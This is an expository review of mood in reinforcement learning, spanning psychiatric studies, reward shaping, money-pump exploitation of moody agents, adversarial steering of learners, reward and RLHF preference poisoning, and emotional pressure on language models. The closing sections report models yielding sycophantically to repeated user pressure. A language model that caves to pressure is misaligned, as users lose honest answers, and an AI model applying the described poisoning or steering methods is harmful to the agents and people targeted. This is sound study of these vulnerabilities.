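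The low-scoring volunteers paid more attention to possible losses after a win than after a loss. High scorers did this less, and patients least of all. The evidence for this trend is thin, since the 95% interval around the estimate of −0.05 ran from −0.11 to −0.0003. Scholl and colleagues point out that healthy people also report doing more unpleasant tasks when they are in a good mood, which may help keep their mood steady. Someone without this habit might keep taking risks after a success.

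This would make mood unstable in a different way from the one Eldar and Niv describe, and Scholl and colleagues say their findings diverge from that earlier work. But their own data give this explanation little support. Patients' moods were less stable from day to day, but a good session lifted happiness by a similar amount in every group, and the link between a day's mood and that day's gambling was not robust. These results do not rule out a mood bias, because the gambles required no learning and the study did not measure whether mood changed the value of an outcome.

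For six weeks, Scholl and colleagues also gave 19 of the patients lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, and 16 a placebo. Neither patients nor staff knew who received which. Lithium did not change risk-taking, symptoms of mania or depression, or the day-to-day spread of mood. Among the 22 patients who had brain scans, those on lithium had a weaker response to outcomes in part of the prefrontal cortex. These results support few conclusions, because doctors use lithium mainly to prevent relapses, and six weeks is too short to see whether it did.

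*Implicit learning across varying temporal scales* (Atkinson, Zokaei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with unstable moods learn differently when no reward is involved. It used largely the same volunteers, 37 with high scores and 37 with low ones, so the two studies are not independent. Five days a week for ten weeks, participants searched for a letter T among Ls on a tablet. Some letter arrangements were repeated every day or every other day, and participants gradually found the T faster in those.

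High scorers improved more slowly across days than low scorers (0.006 versus 0.015 on the measure of learning). The difference was borderline significant; Atkinson and colleagues report P = 0.05, but their test statistic implies about 0.06. For arrangements that came back within one session, high scorers again improved slightly more slowly, but the groups did not differ significantly. The data don't establish that the problem is specific to learning across days. If it is, it would fit the slow adjustment in Zavlis and colleagues' model, although learning where a letter tends to appear is very different from adjusting one's standards in life. Only nine of the high scorers had ever met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder, and only four of those nine had met them for a form of bipolar disorder.

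### Weaker responses to surprise in depression

If depression comes from repeated disappointment, the mood of depressed people should respond to disappointment at least as much as anyone else's. Earlier studies found roughly normal responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, suspected that the effects of depression and anxiety, which often occur together, were cancelling each other out. They used questionnaires to separate what the two share from what is specific to each, and had 1,026 people without a clinical diagnosis rate their mood during a gambling game.

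People with higher depression-specific scores showed a weaker mood response to prediction errors (P < 0.001), while those with higher anxiety-specific scores showed a stronger one (P = 0.009). Both effects are small, and the one for depression accounts for roughly 3% of the differences between people. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for depression in a clinical sample of 116. Higher scores on the factor shared by depression and anxiety went with a lower baseline, which is the mood level in the formula when recent events add nothing.

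These findings fit poorly with the unequal-step-size theory. A constant average surprise of −0.17 can cause a very low mood only if mood responds strongly to surprises, but mood seems to respond less in people with depression-specific traits. A weak response should also make cycles less likely, because it weakens the loop between mood and learned values. A lowered baseline is closer to Byrnes's downward shift. But the baseline is whatever the formula leaves unexplained, so finding a low one in depressed people adds little to the fact that they are depressed.

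Brain scans raise another problem for explaining depression by unequal step sizes. *Treatment-resistant recurrent unipolar and bipolar depression* (2025) reports that patients with unipolar depression, meaning depression without mania, had weaker brain responses to good feedback and stronger responses to bad feedback. If these responses reflect step sizes, the imbalance is the opposite of the one needed to explain depression, because someone who learns more from bad surprises should have low expectations and so be pleasantly surprised on average. Patients with bipolar depression had normal prediction-error signals in the striatum, so a single fault may not explain both kinds of depression.

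The most severely ill patients in these studies were adolescents in hospital. In *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, Wang, Nan and colleagues (2026) compared 58 patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 25 patients without them and 118 healthy adolescents. Each participant made 90 choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, and rated their happiness during the task. The suicidal patients gambled more than both the other patients (P = 0.035) and the healthy group (P = 0.015).

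The formula that best fitted their choices included an attraction to the gamble with the highest possible gain, whatever its value. At a strength of 0.2, for example, this attraction raises the chance of choosing an evenly matched gamble from 50% to 60%. The attraction was stronger in the suicidal patients, but their aversion to risk and losses was about the same as in the other groups. Their mood was lower throughout and rose less after a sure reward, but responded normally to the results of gambles. Among these patients, those whose mood responded least to sure rewards also gambled most.

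A fault in one global signal should affect all rewards similarly, so this selective loss is evidence against the simplest global theories. A formula without expectations also fitted the suicidal patients' mood ratings better than one based on prediction errors. The expected value of a gamble and the prediction error had about equal weight in their mood, so the expectation cancels out: expected value + (reward − expected value) = reward. If this finding holds, the usual definition of mood may fit severely ill patients least well. However, the comparison group of patients was small, nearly all the patients were on medication, and a single session cannot establish causation. Wang, Nan and colleagues found similar results among 747 adult volunteers, 129 of whom reported suicidal thoughts. Those volunteers also took part in the study of depression and anxiety, so the two papers support each other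 less than studies of separate samples would.

There is some separate evidence for the role of beliefs about control. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025) measured how likely people thought it was that a costly action would prevent a bad outcome. This belief was stronger in people with more positive feelings. It was also similar across two different tasks and on two occasions, and no one has shown the same consistency for the mood bias. *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* (2026) studied about 60 people, most without severe symptoms. When rewards were high, those with higher depression scores adjusted their effort more to how much control they had. This only partly fits the theory, because someone who firmly believes that nothing works should pay less attention to actual control.

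### Months-long episodes and sleep

For bipolar disorder, the evidence slightly favours an excessive mood bias. This evidence comes from the traits of healthy people and one inconclusive comparison of patients, but the rival theories have been tested even less. For depression, the evidence points to a low baseline, weak responses to good events and little faith in one's own actions. The theories of valence and control describe this pattern better than a running average of disappointments. The drug experiment with healthy volunteers is compatible with both views, because citalopram strengthened the effect of a good mood on learning without making people happier about winning.

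None of the theories explains how long episodes last. In the gambling experiments, the effect of an outcome on happiness fades by about 39% per trial. If the step sizes for mood and for values were both 0.39, a full mood cycle would take about 16 outcomes. But if a patient's cycle takes six months and 100 outcomes a day are worth noticing, the cycle lasts 18,000 outcomes, which requires step sizes of about 0.00035, roughly a thousand times smaller. The slow-moving standard doesn't solve the problem, because with a step size of 0.001 it would move halfway to a new level in about a week at the same rate of events. People may have a second, much slower mood that laboratory games do not detect, but then we learn little from the games about the mood that matters in illness.

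The reinforcement-learning models also have difficulty explaining the effects of sleep, because in them mood and expectations change only when an outcome arrives. Eight hours asleep should therefore have the same effect as eight hours awake in a dark room. But a night without sleep often relieves depression, usually only until the person sleeps again. People with mania sleep very little, and losing sleep can set off an episode. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that poor sleep might explain why their high scorers learned more slowly across days, because the brain strengthens new memories during sleep, but they did not test this.

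## Overgeneralisation: when one signal touches every value

An equal drop in the valence of every thought would not change the choices of someone who only compared plans with each other. Similarly, a mood can change every value an agent learns without changing its choices, as long as the ranking of its options stays the same.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which option is best. If two routes are worth 10 and 8, a factor of 1.2 makes them worth 12 and 9.6. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the ranking in a task that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on every step adds 100 to every value, so the original 10 and 8 become 110 and 108.

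Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another harmless change, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Every move then earns a bonus:

bonus = discount factor × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Walking from the hall to the kitchen gives a bonus of 9, and walking back gives −10. The round trip is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such bonuses lower the value of every action in a state by that state's Φ, so the best action stays the same. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are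 Equivalent* that an agent whose starting values equal the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. An ordinary mood bonus depends on recent surprises and doesn't have the required form, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

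Behaviour can change even when the ranking of actions stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which changes in reward affect which kinds of agent. Many agents choose at random but favour better actions more strongly as the gap between values grows. Suppose such an agent picks the better of two routes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × gap)). With values of 10 and 8, it picks the better one 73% of the time. If a good mood multiplies both values by 1.5, this rises to 82%, and the agent explores less.

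Learning speed can also change. Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward in a task where an agent accepts or rejects jobs in a queue. The best policy stayed the same, but a standard learner progressed quite differently in each version.

### When the agent can stop

If a task can end, a constant bonus per step favours prolonging it, and a constant penalty favours stopping. For example, a robot might receive a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and lose 1 for each step.

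- A good mood adds 2 to every step. A 2-step route goes from 8 to 12, but a 10-step detour goes from 0 to 20.
- A bad mood subtracts 2 from every step. A 5-step delivery goes from 5 to −5, so the robot does better by giving up and getting 0.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes a simple example of this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the task. Every reward is 1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are 1.

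The effect also appears in agents that learn by imitating an expert. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), an imitator that receives only positive rewards may keep looping to collect them instead of finishing the task. A language model can also end its task, by finishing its answer, so *Length Value Model* (2026) distinguishes a direct penalty on length, which changes what the model optimises, from a potential-based bonus, which leaves the original objective unchanged.

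Subtracting a running average of reward can do even more damage here. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, and subtracting it turns every reward into 0, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

The formula for potential-based shaping explains why it matters whether a task ends. In a task that never ends, a constant bonus is a special case of this shaping, with the same potential everywhere. But the potential must be zero wherever a task ends, so the bonus on the last step needs a correction. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates its size. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is harmless only if the bonus on the final step is 100 instead of 1. Every run then gains the same discounted total of 100, however long it lasts, but a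 mood doesn't include this larger final bonus.

Leaving out the correction can reverse a choice. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one final state has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 100, but the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the first state appears to be worth 900 and entering the second 109.

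The correction has a side effect during learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes an agent that crosses a grid towards a goal, where stepping into lava ends the run. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, the best step forward from a square at half the maximum distance earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5. Reaching the goal is still the better policy under the task's own reward, but an agent that has not yet found the goal could easily be misled.

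A mood that multiplies rewards avoids the problem with endings if its strength stays constant and it multiplies costs by the same factor, but neither condition is easy to meet. In the delivery example, doubling every reward and cost makes the short route worth 16 and leaves the detour at 0.

### Costs, and values learned in different moods

A mood that changes rewards but not costs makes demanding options more attractive.

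- An easy job pays 6 and costs 2 in effort, and a hard job pays 10 and costs 7. The easy job is better, by 4 to 3.
- If a good mood multiplies only the pay by 1.5, the jobs seem to be worth 7 and 8, and the agent picks the hard one.

Similarly, quiz participants studied by Heerema and colleagues accepted risk, delay or effort for a larger reward slightly more often when they were in a good mood. Eldar and Niv's formula, by contrast, also multiplies negative rewards. Applied literally with f = 1.2, it makes a loss of 10 count as a loss of 12 in the best mood. An engineer who wanted good moods to soften losses would have to treat gains and losses differently, which would change the trade-off between them.

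Moods also vary over time, so an agent learns about different options under different biases, and its estimates stop being comparable.

- With f = 1.2, an agent learns about option A, worth 10, in the best possible mood and estimates it at 12.
- It learns about option B, worth 11, in the worst possible mood and estimates it at 9.2, so it prefers A.

People with strong hypomanic traits showed this kind of preference between slot machines. At f = 1.2, one option can be up to 44% better than another and still be valued less (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

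The mistake can outlast both moods. Once mood is neutral, the agent keeps choosing A, and its estimate of A falls back to 10. But its estimate of B stays at 9.2 because it never tries B. If the agent explores by trying B once in every 20 choices, with a step size of 0.1, it needs six tries, or about 120 choices, to discover that B is better. An underestimate can last indefinitely because, unlike an overestimate, it discourages the agent from taking the action that would correct it. This can happen even when the mood bias is below the stability threshold and mood has stopped swinging.

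A designer could try to remove the lasting bias by using mood itself as a potential, so that the agent receives the discounted new mood minus the old mood instead of a bonus for being in a good mood. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports that the guarantee holds even when a potential changes over time, but *Length Value Model* recommends keeping the potential fixed during training. Bonuses from a changing potential still cancel if each mood value is added once and subtracted once on the next step, and if mood counts as zero at the end of the task. However, they could distort choices during learning.

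### How far a surprise should spread

Comparing biased estimates is one problem. Another is deciding how much a surprise about one thing should change the estimate of something else. If changes in two rewards have equal variance and a correlation of ρ (rho), the best linear estimate is

expected change in the second reward = ρ × inferred change in the first

Suppose an agent infers that the reward for one task has risen by 10. It should raise its estimate for the other task by 8 if ρ is 0.8, and leave that estimate unchanged if ρ is 0. If the agent has a mood that always transfers half of any change, it raises the second estimate by 5 in both cases, which is 3 too little when the tasks are closely related and 5 too much when they are unrelated.

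Mood transfers a fraction k of the first change to the prediction of the second. If the changes average zero, the average squared error of this prediction is the variance of the second change multiplied by 1 − 2kρ + k². The table gives this error as a multiple of the variance.

| Correlation ρ | No transfer | Mood that transfers half | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
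| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

A positive transfer improves on no transfer only if k is less than 2ρ, so a mood that transfers half helps only if the correlation is above 0.25. Transfer does even more harm when the correlation is negative. A heatwave that brings an ice-cream stall unexpected profits reduces sales at the umbrella stall next door, but a good mood raises expectations for both.

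Tuning the mood helps only up to a point. If half of all pairs of rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half have none, the best single value of k is 0.4. The average error then falls from 1 to 0.84, compared with 0.68 for an agent that uses the right transfer for each pair. This is half of the possible improvement, and the error for the unrelated pairs rises by 16%.

In the fruit-tree model, the amount transferred depends on how soon the animal visits the next tree, not on whether the two trees have anything in common. Eldar and colleagues acknowledge that moods affect judgements about unrelated things and can reinforce irrelevant actions. They suggest that this may be why people think of moods as irrational.

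### The cost of finding the right causes

It is more accurate to infer which rewards share a cause, and to let a surprise about one reward update estimates only for rewards with the same cause. Eldar and colleagues think mood approximates this calculation, which soon requires a lot of computation as the number of options grows. An agent with 100 options would have to track 4,950 correlations, one for each pair. It could instead group the options by cause, but even 10 options can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

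Learning which rewards change together also takes a lot of data. After an agent observes 100 simultaneous changes in two unrelated rewards, its estimate of their correlation still has a standard error of about 0.1. An agent that samples one option at a time doesn't observe simultaneous changes directly, and the causes of these changes may themselves change before it has learned them.

One compromise would be to keep a separate mood for each domain. An agent with one mood for deliveries and another for cleaning would need to store only two numbers, and a lucky day of deliveries would not make cleaning seem more rewarding. Someone would still have to draw the boundaries between domains, and any mistake would either block useful transfer or let surprises spread too far. Separate moods also wouldn't prevent every kind of spillover, since narrow training can change a language model's behaviour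 broadly even when no mood is known to be involved.

### Lottery tickets after an unexpected win

People seem to let surprises affect unrelated decisions, though the changes in the best field evidence are very small. *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling* (Otto, Fleming and Glimcher, 2016) compared daily lottery sales in New York City with local sports results and sunshine. The study used only games with fixed odds and prizes, so a ticket was worth the same every day. New Yorkers spend about $1.3 billion a year on these games.

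For each team, Otto and colleagues kept a running average of wins, with a step size of 0.1, and subtracted it from the latest result. They then added up these prediction errors across the local teams that played that day. They treated sunshine similarly, so a bright day counted as a bigger surprise after a cloudy week. They explored the 2011 data first, then tested their main hypothesis on the 2012 data, adjusting for weekdays, months, holidays, paydays and severe weather.

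When the sports surprise was one standard deviation higher, people spent about 0.29% more on tickets the next day. For surprise about sunshine, the increase was about 0.35% on the same day (P < 0.0001 for both). Neither wins minus losses (P = 0.108) nor the amount of sunshine (P = 0.389) significantly predicted sales, so expectations seem to matter. Surprises involving teams from six other metropolitan areas did not have the same effect on New Yorkers.

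Otto and colleagues report that large surprises shifted daily sales by up to 0.5%. They also estimate that people spend about $160,000 more on a day when several teams unexpectedly win. These figures are inconsistent. Average daily sales are about $3.6 million, so 0.5% is $18,000, while $160,000 is about 4.5%. The 0.5% figure agrees better with their regression results.

The very low P values may also overstate the evidence. The 2012 analysis covered 157 neighbourhoods, but all of them experienced the same sports results on the same day, and their lottery sales tended to rise and fall together. They therefore provide much less evidence than 157 independent samples would. The sunshine result could also arise because people put off errands during a cloudy spell and buy their tickets when the sun comes out.

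A follow-up study, *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior* (Otto and Eichstaedt, 2018), found the same link between surprises and lottery sales in 2013 data from New York and Chicago. It also estimated mood from 5.2 million Twitter posts across six metropolitan areas. Posts were slightly more positive after unexpected sports success (P = 0.01) and on unexpectedly sunny days (P = 0.023). In Los Angeles, where sunshine varied least, mood did not improve on unexpectedly sunny days.

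Lottery sales were higher on days when posts were more positive. In the neighbourhoods that responded most, people each spent an extra 1.9 cents per day in Chicago and 1.2 cents in New York when mood was two standard deviations above average.

Mood explained only part of the link between surprises and gambling. In Chicago, it accounted for about 7% of the effect of sports and 18% of the effect of sunshine. In New York, it accounted for a statistically significant part of the sports effect but not of the sunshine effect. These shares may be too low, because Twitter posts measure a city's mood poorly and people who post tend to be younger and more educated than lottery players. But the earlier study also suggested explanations that don't involve mood. Surprises might increase risk-taking directly through dopamine, or one unlikely event might make others seem more likely.

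A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that mood causes the gambling, which field data alone cannot establish. In *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, participants chose between real lotteries while listening to happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing. Their choices changed with the music in a way consistent with a change in how much weight they gave to the odds. Neither they nor the New York lottery players had much to learn from the outcomes, so neither result shows that mood distorts learned values.

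## Exploitation: steering an agent through its mood

New York's lottery sells slightly more tickets after local teams win unexpectedly, though it doesn't control the results. Someone who could arrange such surprises for an agent, or detect when its mood had changed, might profit more reliably. They could trade with the agent while its mood distorts the prices it will accept, or distort what it learns so that it keeps favouring a particular option after the mood has passed.

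### Selling high and buying back low

Suppose a good is worth 10 to an agent with a mood bias f of 1.3, and mood scales the price the agent will accept just as it scales a reward.

- At a mood of +0.5, the agent values the good at 10 × 1.3^0.5, or about 11.40.
- At a mood of −0.5, it values the same good at 10 × 1.3^(−0.5), or about 8.77.

A trader sells the agent the good for just under 11.40 and buys it back for just over 8.77 once the agent's mood has dropped. The agent is back where it started, but about 2.63 poorer. If the trader can repeat this, the agent is what philosophers and economists call a money pump.

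Eldar and Niv apply the bias to rewards the agent receives, not to prices, so the example must also assume that mood biases the prices the agent accepts. This is plausible for people, who accepted more risk, delay and effort for a reward when a quiz had put them in a good mood. *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) describes similar effects of the weather on purchases. Customers who order winter clothing on a colder day are more likely to return it. An outdoor cinema sold more advance tickets in sunny weather, though the weather then did not predict the weather on the day of the film. The weather studies did not measure mood, and a customer who returns a coat for a full refund loses little, whereas a money pump requires the trader to buy the item back for less than the agent paid.

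### What the pump needs

The trader makes a profit only if all of the following hold:

1. The trader can change the agent's mood, or at least tell when it has changed.
2. Mood affects the value of the good more than the value of money.
3. The agent trades on its present valuation.
4. No rival offers the agent a better price.
5. The price gap covers the cost of the surprises and of the trading.

The trader can exploit the agent's mood only if it doesn't scale the value of money and the good equally. If a good mood made 10 units of money seem like 11.40 as well, the agent would still pay no more than 10 for the good, leaving the trader no price gap. Mood might not bias the agent's valuation of money if the agent values money for what it can buy later, in some other mood, but values the good for what it provides now.

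A surprise can easily cost the trader more than it earns. With a mood step size of 0.1, an unexpected gift of about 5.5 lifts a neutral mood to 0.5. The trader can then sell at 11.40, wait for the mood to fade and buy back at 10, which earns 1.40 per unit. After paying for the gift, the trader loses about 4 on one unit. Four units earn 5.60, barely more than the gift cost. But if the good is worth 1,000, the same gift lets the trader earn 140 per unit. The danger arises because mood is global, so one surprise about anything changes the price of everything the agent trades, however much that is.

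The gift also goes to the agent, so whenever the gift costs more than the trades bring in, the agent comes out ahead.

A repeated gift has less effect each time. If the agent updates its expectation of gifts with a step size of 0.1, the eighth gift of 5.5 is less than half as surprising as the first and raises the price by only 0.70. To keep the surprise constant, the trader would have to keep increasing the gifts, and the tenth would have to be 10.4.

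Learning what to expect protects the agent only against gifts it can predict. Suppose the trader gives 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent learns to expect 5.5, so it is pleased by 5.5 when a gift comes and disappointed by 5.5 when none does. The trader can sell after a gift and buy back after a disappointment. If the agent's mood returns to neutral in between, the trader sells each unit for 2.63 more than it pays to buy it back, and five units bring in 13.2.

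The trader may not need to pay for surprises if they can recognise the agent's mood and time their offers to it. With a steady reward of 10 and equal step sizes, an agent with f = 1.3 is above the stability threshold, so after any disturbance its mood keeps swinging past +0.5 and −0.5.

Leaving aside rivals and foresight, a round of trades is profitable when

units × true value × (f^(high mood) − f^(low mood)) > cost of surprises + cost of trading

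### Foresight, competition and rationality

An agent that can predict its own mood can defend itself well. When offered the good at 11.30, it can foresee that it would later sell it for 8.90 and lose 2.40, so it can refuse. It could also divide its valuation by f^mood to recover the true value of 10. Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004) reaches a related conclusion about people whose preferences change over time. It finds that when trading has costs, a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is plausible only if that person mispredicts their own future behaviour.

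Foresight is less reliable against the classic pump, which exploits a circle of preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* explains that a person who looks ahead would stop after one swap, but it also constructs a sequence of offers that defeats foresight. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another, which relies on a persistent exploiter, and considers the reply that someone who sticks to a plan can't be exploited. These constructions don't carry over directly to an agent with a mood, because its preferences are consistent at any one moment but change between trades.

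Competition can also protect the agent. If several traders offer the good, they will undercut 11.40 until the price approaches 10, and rival buyers will bid up 8.77. Yariv and Laibson show that without trading costs, competitive markets rule out this kind of exploitation. But *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that a later version of their result requires time-separable preferences, meaning roughly that what someone wants now doesn't depend on what they consumed before. A mood carries earlier outcomes forward, so the guarantee may not apply to an agent that has one. Even if it does, an artificial agent that deals with a single platform would have no competing offers.

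An agent can be vulnerable to a mood pump without being irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts exploitation as evidence of irrationality only if the victim knows the whole set-up in advance, because even a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more. The argument also assumes that preferences stay fixed, whereas a mood changes them.

Krügel and Uhl add that preferences that depend on a person's state can be reasonable. In one experiment they discuss, office workers chose snacks to eat a week later. Those who were hungry when the snack arrived chose chocolate over apples more often, and it isn't obvious that their earlier choice was the true one. Economists tend to trust the later preference when hunger explains the change and the earlier one when temptation does, although hunger and temptation are hard to tell apart. Krügel and Uhl prefer to treat the person as having conflicting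 preferences, neither of which is a mistake.

This defence works for a moody agent only if mood changes how much the agent benefits from the item. If the agent uses the item at once and gets 11.40 from it, then 11.40 is a fair price. In the main model, mood changes only the perceived reward while the real reward stays at 10, so the agent has overpaid by its designer's standard.

Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that agents with cyclic preferences can escape exploitation in ways that leave the underlying irrationality in place. Similarly, an agent whose valuations shift with its mood could protect itself from traders by refusing every trade, but its valuations would still swing.

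### One gift and 33 choices

An outsider can distort the agent's learning without trading with it. Suppose suppliers A and B both reliably deliver a reward of 10, the agent has learned this, and the outsider wants it to use A. The agent has f = 1.3 and both step sizes are 0.1. Just before the agent next uses A, the outsider gives it an unexpected reward of 5.5, unrelated to either supplier.

Mood rises to 0.5, so A's usual delivery looks like 11.40. That is itself better than expected, so it raises both the mood and the estimate of A.

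| Uses of A since the gift | Mood | Estimate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 10.72 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 11.32 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 11.75 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 11.39 |
| 32 | −0.73 | 10.16 |
| 33 | −0.77 | 9.97 |

By the twenty-fifth use, mood is almost neutral, but the agent still overrates A by 1.39. If it always picks the supplier with the higher estimate, it uses A 33 times in a row before switching. A delivers exactly 10 every time, so someone who checked only A's deliveries would find nothing wrong.

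The method gives the outsider little control over what the agent does after it switches. The agent is in a bad mood by then, so B's first delivery looks like about 8.2, and the agent soon underrates B as well. Arranging disappointments while the agent is trying B would probably have a longer effect, since underestimates tend to last. It may therefore be easier to turn an agent against a rival than to make it favour the outsider for long.

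Eldar and Niv's wheel-of-fortune draw influenced people with strong hypomanic traits in roughly this way, by changing their actual mood. Of the 25 participants with usable brain scans, the top quarter had an estimated f above 1.3, so the value of f in these examples is not extreme, though such estimates are noisy.

The draw would have been a poor way to make money, because seven dollars is worth 28 payouts from the machines and each game had only 42 choices. Participants also faced no opponent who adapted to them.

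### Steering learners that have no mood

Much stronger steering is possible without relying on mood. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 participants in an earlier experiment. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person's choices, and tested the adversary on 157 new people.

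Each person chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. An adversary placed the rewards to steer people toward one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 to each square. People still chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary tended to place the target's rewards where the person would find them and the other square's rewards where the person would miss them, so the target seemed to be rewarded more often.

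The same approach worked in two other tasks:

- 139 people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. They made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order of the symbols, against 9.5 when the order was random.
- In an investment game, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, which then chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first and much less later. Another, trained for fairness, made the two sides' earnings more equal.

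Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learners, programs that keep a separate value estimate for each action and correct it by a fraction of each prediction error. Q-learners have no mood, but the adversary still got them to choose its target action 73.4% of the time, so leaving mood out of an agent would not make it safe from manipulation. The neural network that imitated people could in principle have something like a mood in its internal state, but the study did not look for one.

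The adversary's success depends heavily on an accurate model of the victim. The adversary trained on human choices achieved only 55.2% against Q-learners, and the one trained on Q-learners achieved 58.1% against the simulated person. To exploit an agent's mood, an outsider would probably also need to know how strongly the agent reacts to surprises and how quickly its mood fades.

People can even be steered with predictable rewards. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an algorithm entered in a competition with nearly the same rules. It rewarded the target option in a simple, regular pattern, and suspended the pattern whenever the participant tried the other option. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average,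 compared with 24.6 for the rest. Because the algorithm relied on regularity, a mood that responds to surprise can't alone explain its success.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm, based on a psychological idea, beat every other entry in a competition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, a report on such a competition, instead finds that quantitative models of choice worked best. The findings may differ because they compare different groups of entries, since the competition had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for algorithms that adapted to each participant.

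### Poisoned rewards

Reward poisoning is a more direct attack, in which an outsider alters an agent's rewards so that it learns the behaviour the outsider wants. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when limited changes to the rewards are enough for this attack to succeed in environments where rewards depend on a weighted sum of features.

Their test checks whether the attacker can find weights that leave the rewards for the desired behaviour unchanged but make every alternative look worse. If such weights exist, the attacker has to tamper with rewards only when the agent strays. A good learner strays less and less often, so the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the length of training. If no such weights exist, the total grows in proportion to the length of training for at least one standard learning method.

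An environment can prevent an attacker from steering the agent. Suppose the attacker favours an action with a reward of 1, and another action has exactly twice its features. Any weights that give the favoured action a value of 1 give the other a value of 2, so the attacker cannot make the other action look worse.

The analysis does not include a mood, and its guarantee may not hold for an agent that has one. Mood makes the perceived reward for an action also depend on recent surprises elsewhere, so an attacker might change how two actions compare by tampering with a third. No one appears to have worked out whether this makes resistant environments vulnerable.

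Attackers can also target things other than rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews attacks that alter an agent's actions or environment, and itself studies attacks on the human preference data that developers use to train language models. None of these attacks requires a mood-like signal.

### Emotional pressure on language models

Language models respond to emotional text, but the evidence so far suggests that emotional pressure has weak and inconsistent effects. It may therefore not be an easy way to steer them through something like a mood.

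Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested agents on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly chooses from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more each time but lose money overall because of large penalties. Before playing, a model imagined and described a scene meant to produce happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety.

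On average, the emotions did not significantly change how well the agents chose, but anger had effects in some cases. When angry, one simple agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier (P = 0.0003), while the same design based on GPT-oss-20b settled later. With four models and three agent designs, a few differences could arise by chance, though a P value of 0.0003 is hard to explain that way. Neither change reliably made later choices better or worse.

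This experiment resembles only half of the loop between mood and learned values, because the emotional scene stayed the same throughout the game regardless of wins and losses. Ho and colleagues suggest changing the emotional content after particular wins or losses, which would be a closer test. All the models were also small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a simulated user repeatedly pressed eight models to accept a particular answer. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of cases and emotional appeals in 13.2%. When the models and questions were the same, emotional wording lowered the success rate by 3.2 percentage points. Models ended up agreeing 2,453 times, 84% of them right after the first push. If pressure built up in a mood-like sum, one would expect more models to give way later, although the most easily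 persuaded would still give way first.

In some cases, a change in the user's mood had a larger effect than a constant mood. When a user went from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's support for the user's personal choice fell from 85% to 30% in one turn. With a user who was in despair throughout, support at the same point was 72%. This resembles the way a mood responds to surprises. But a person's sudden despair is also a good reason to reconsider their plan, so the result isn't evidence of a mood in the model.

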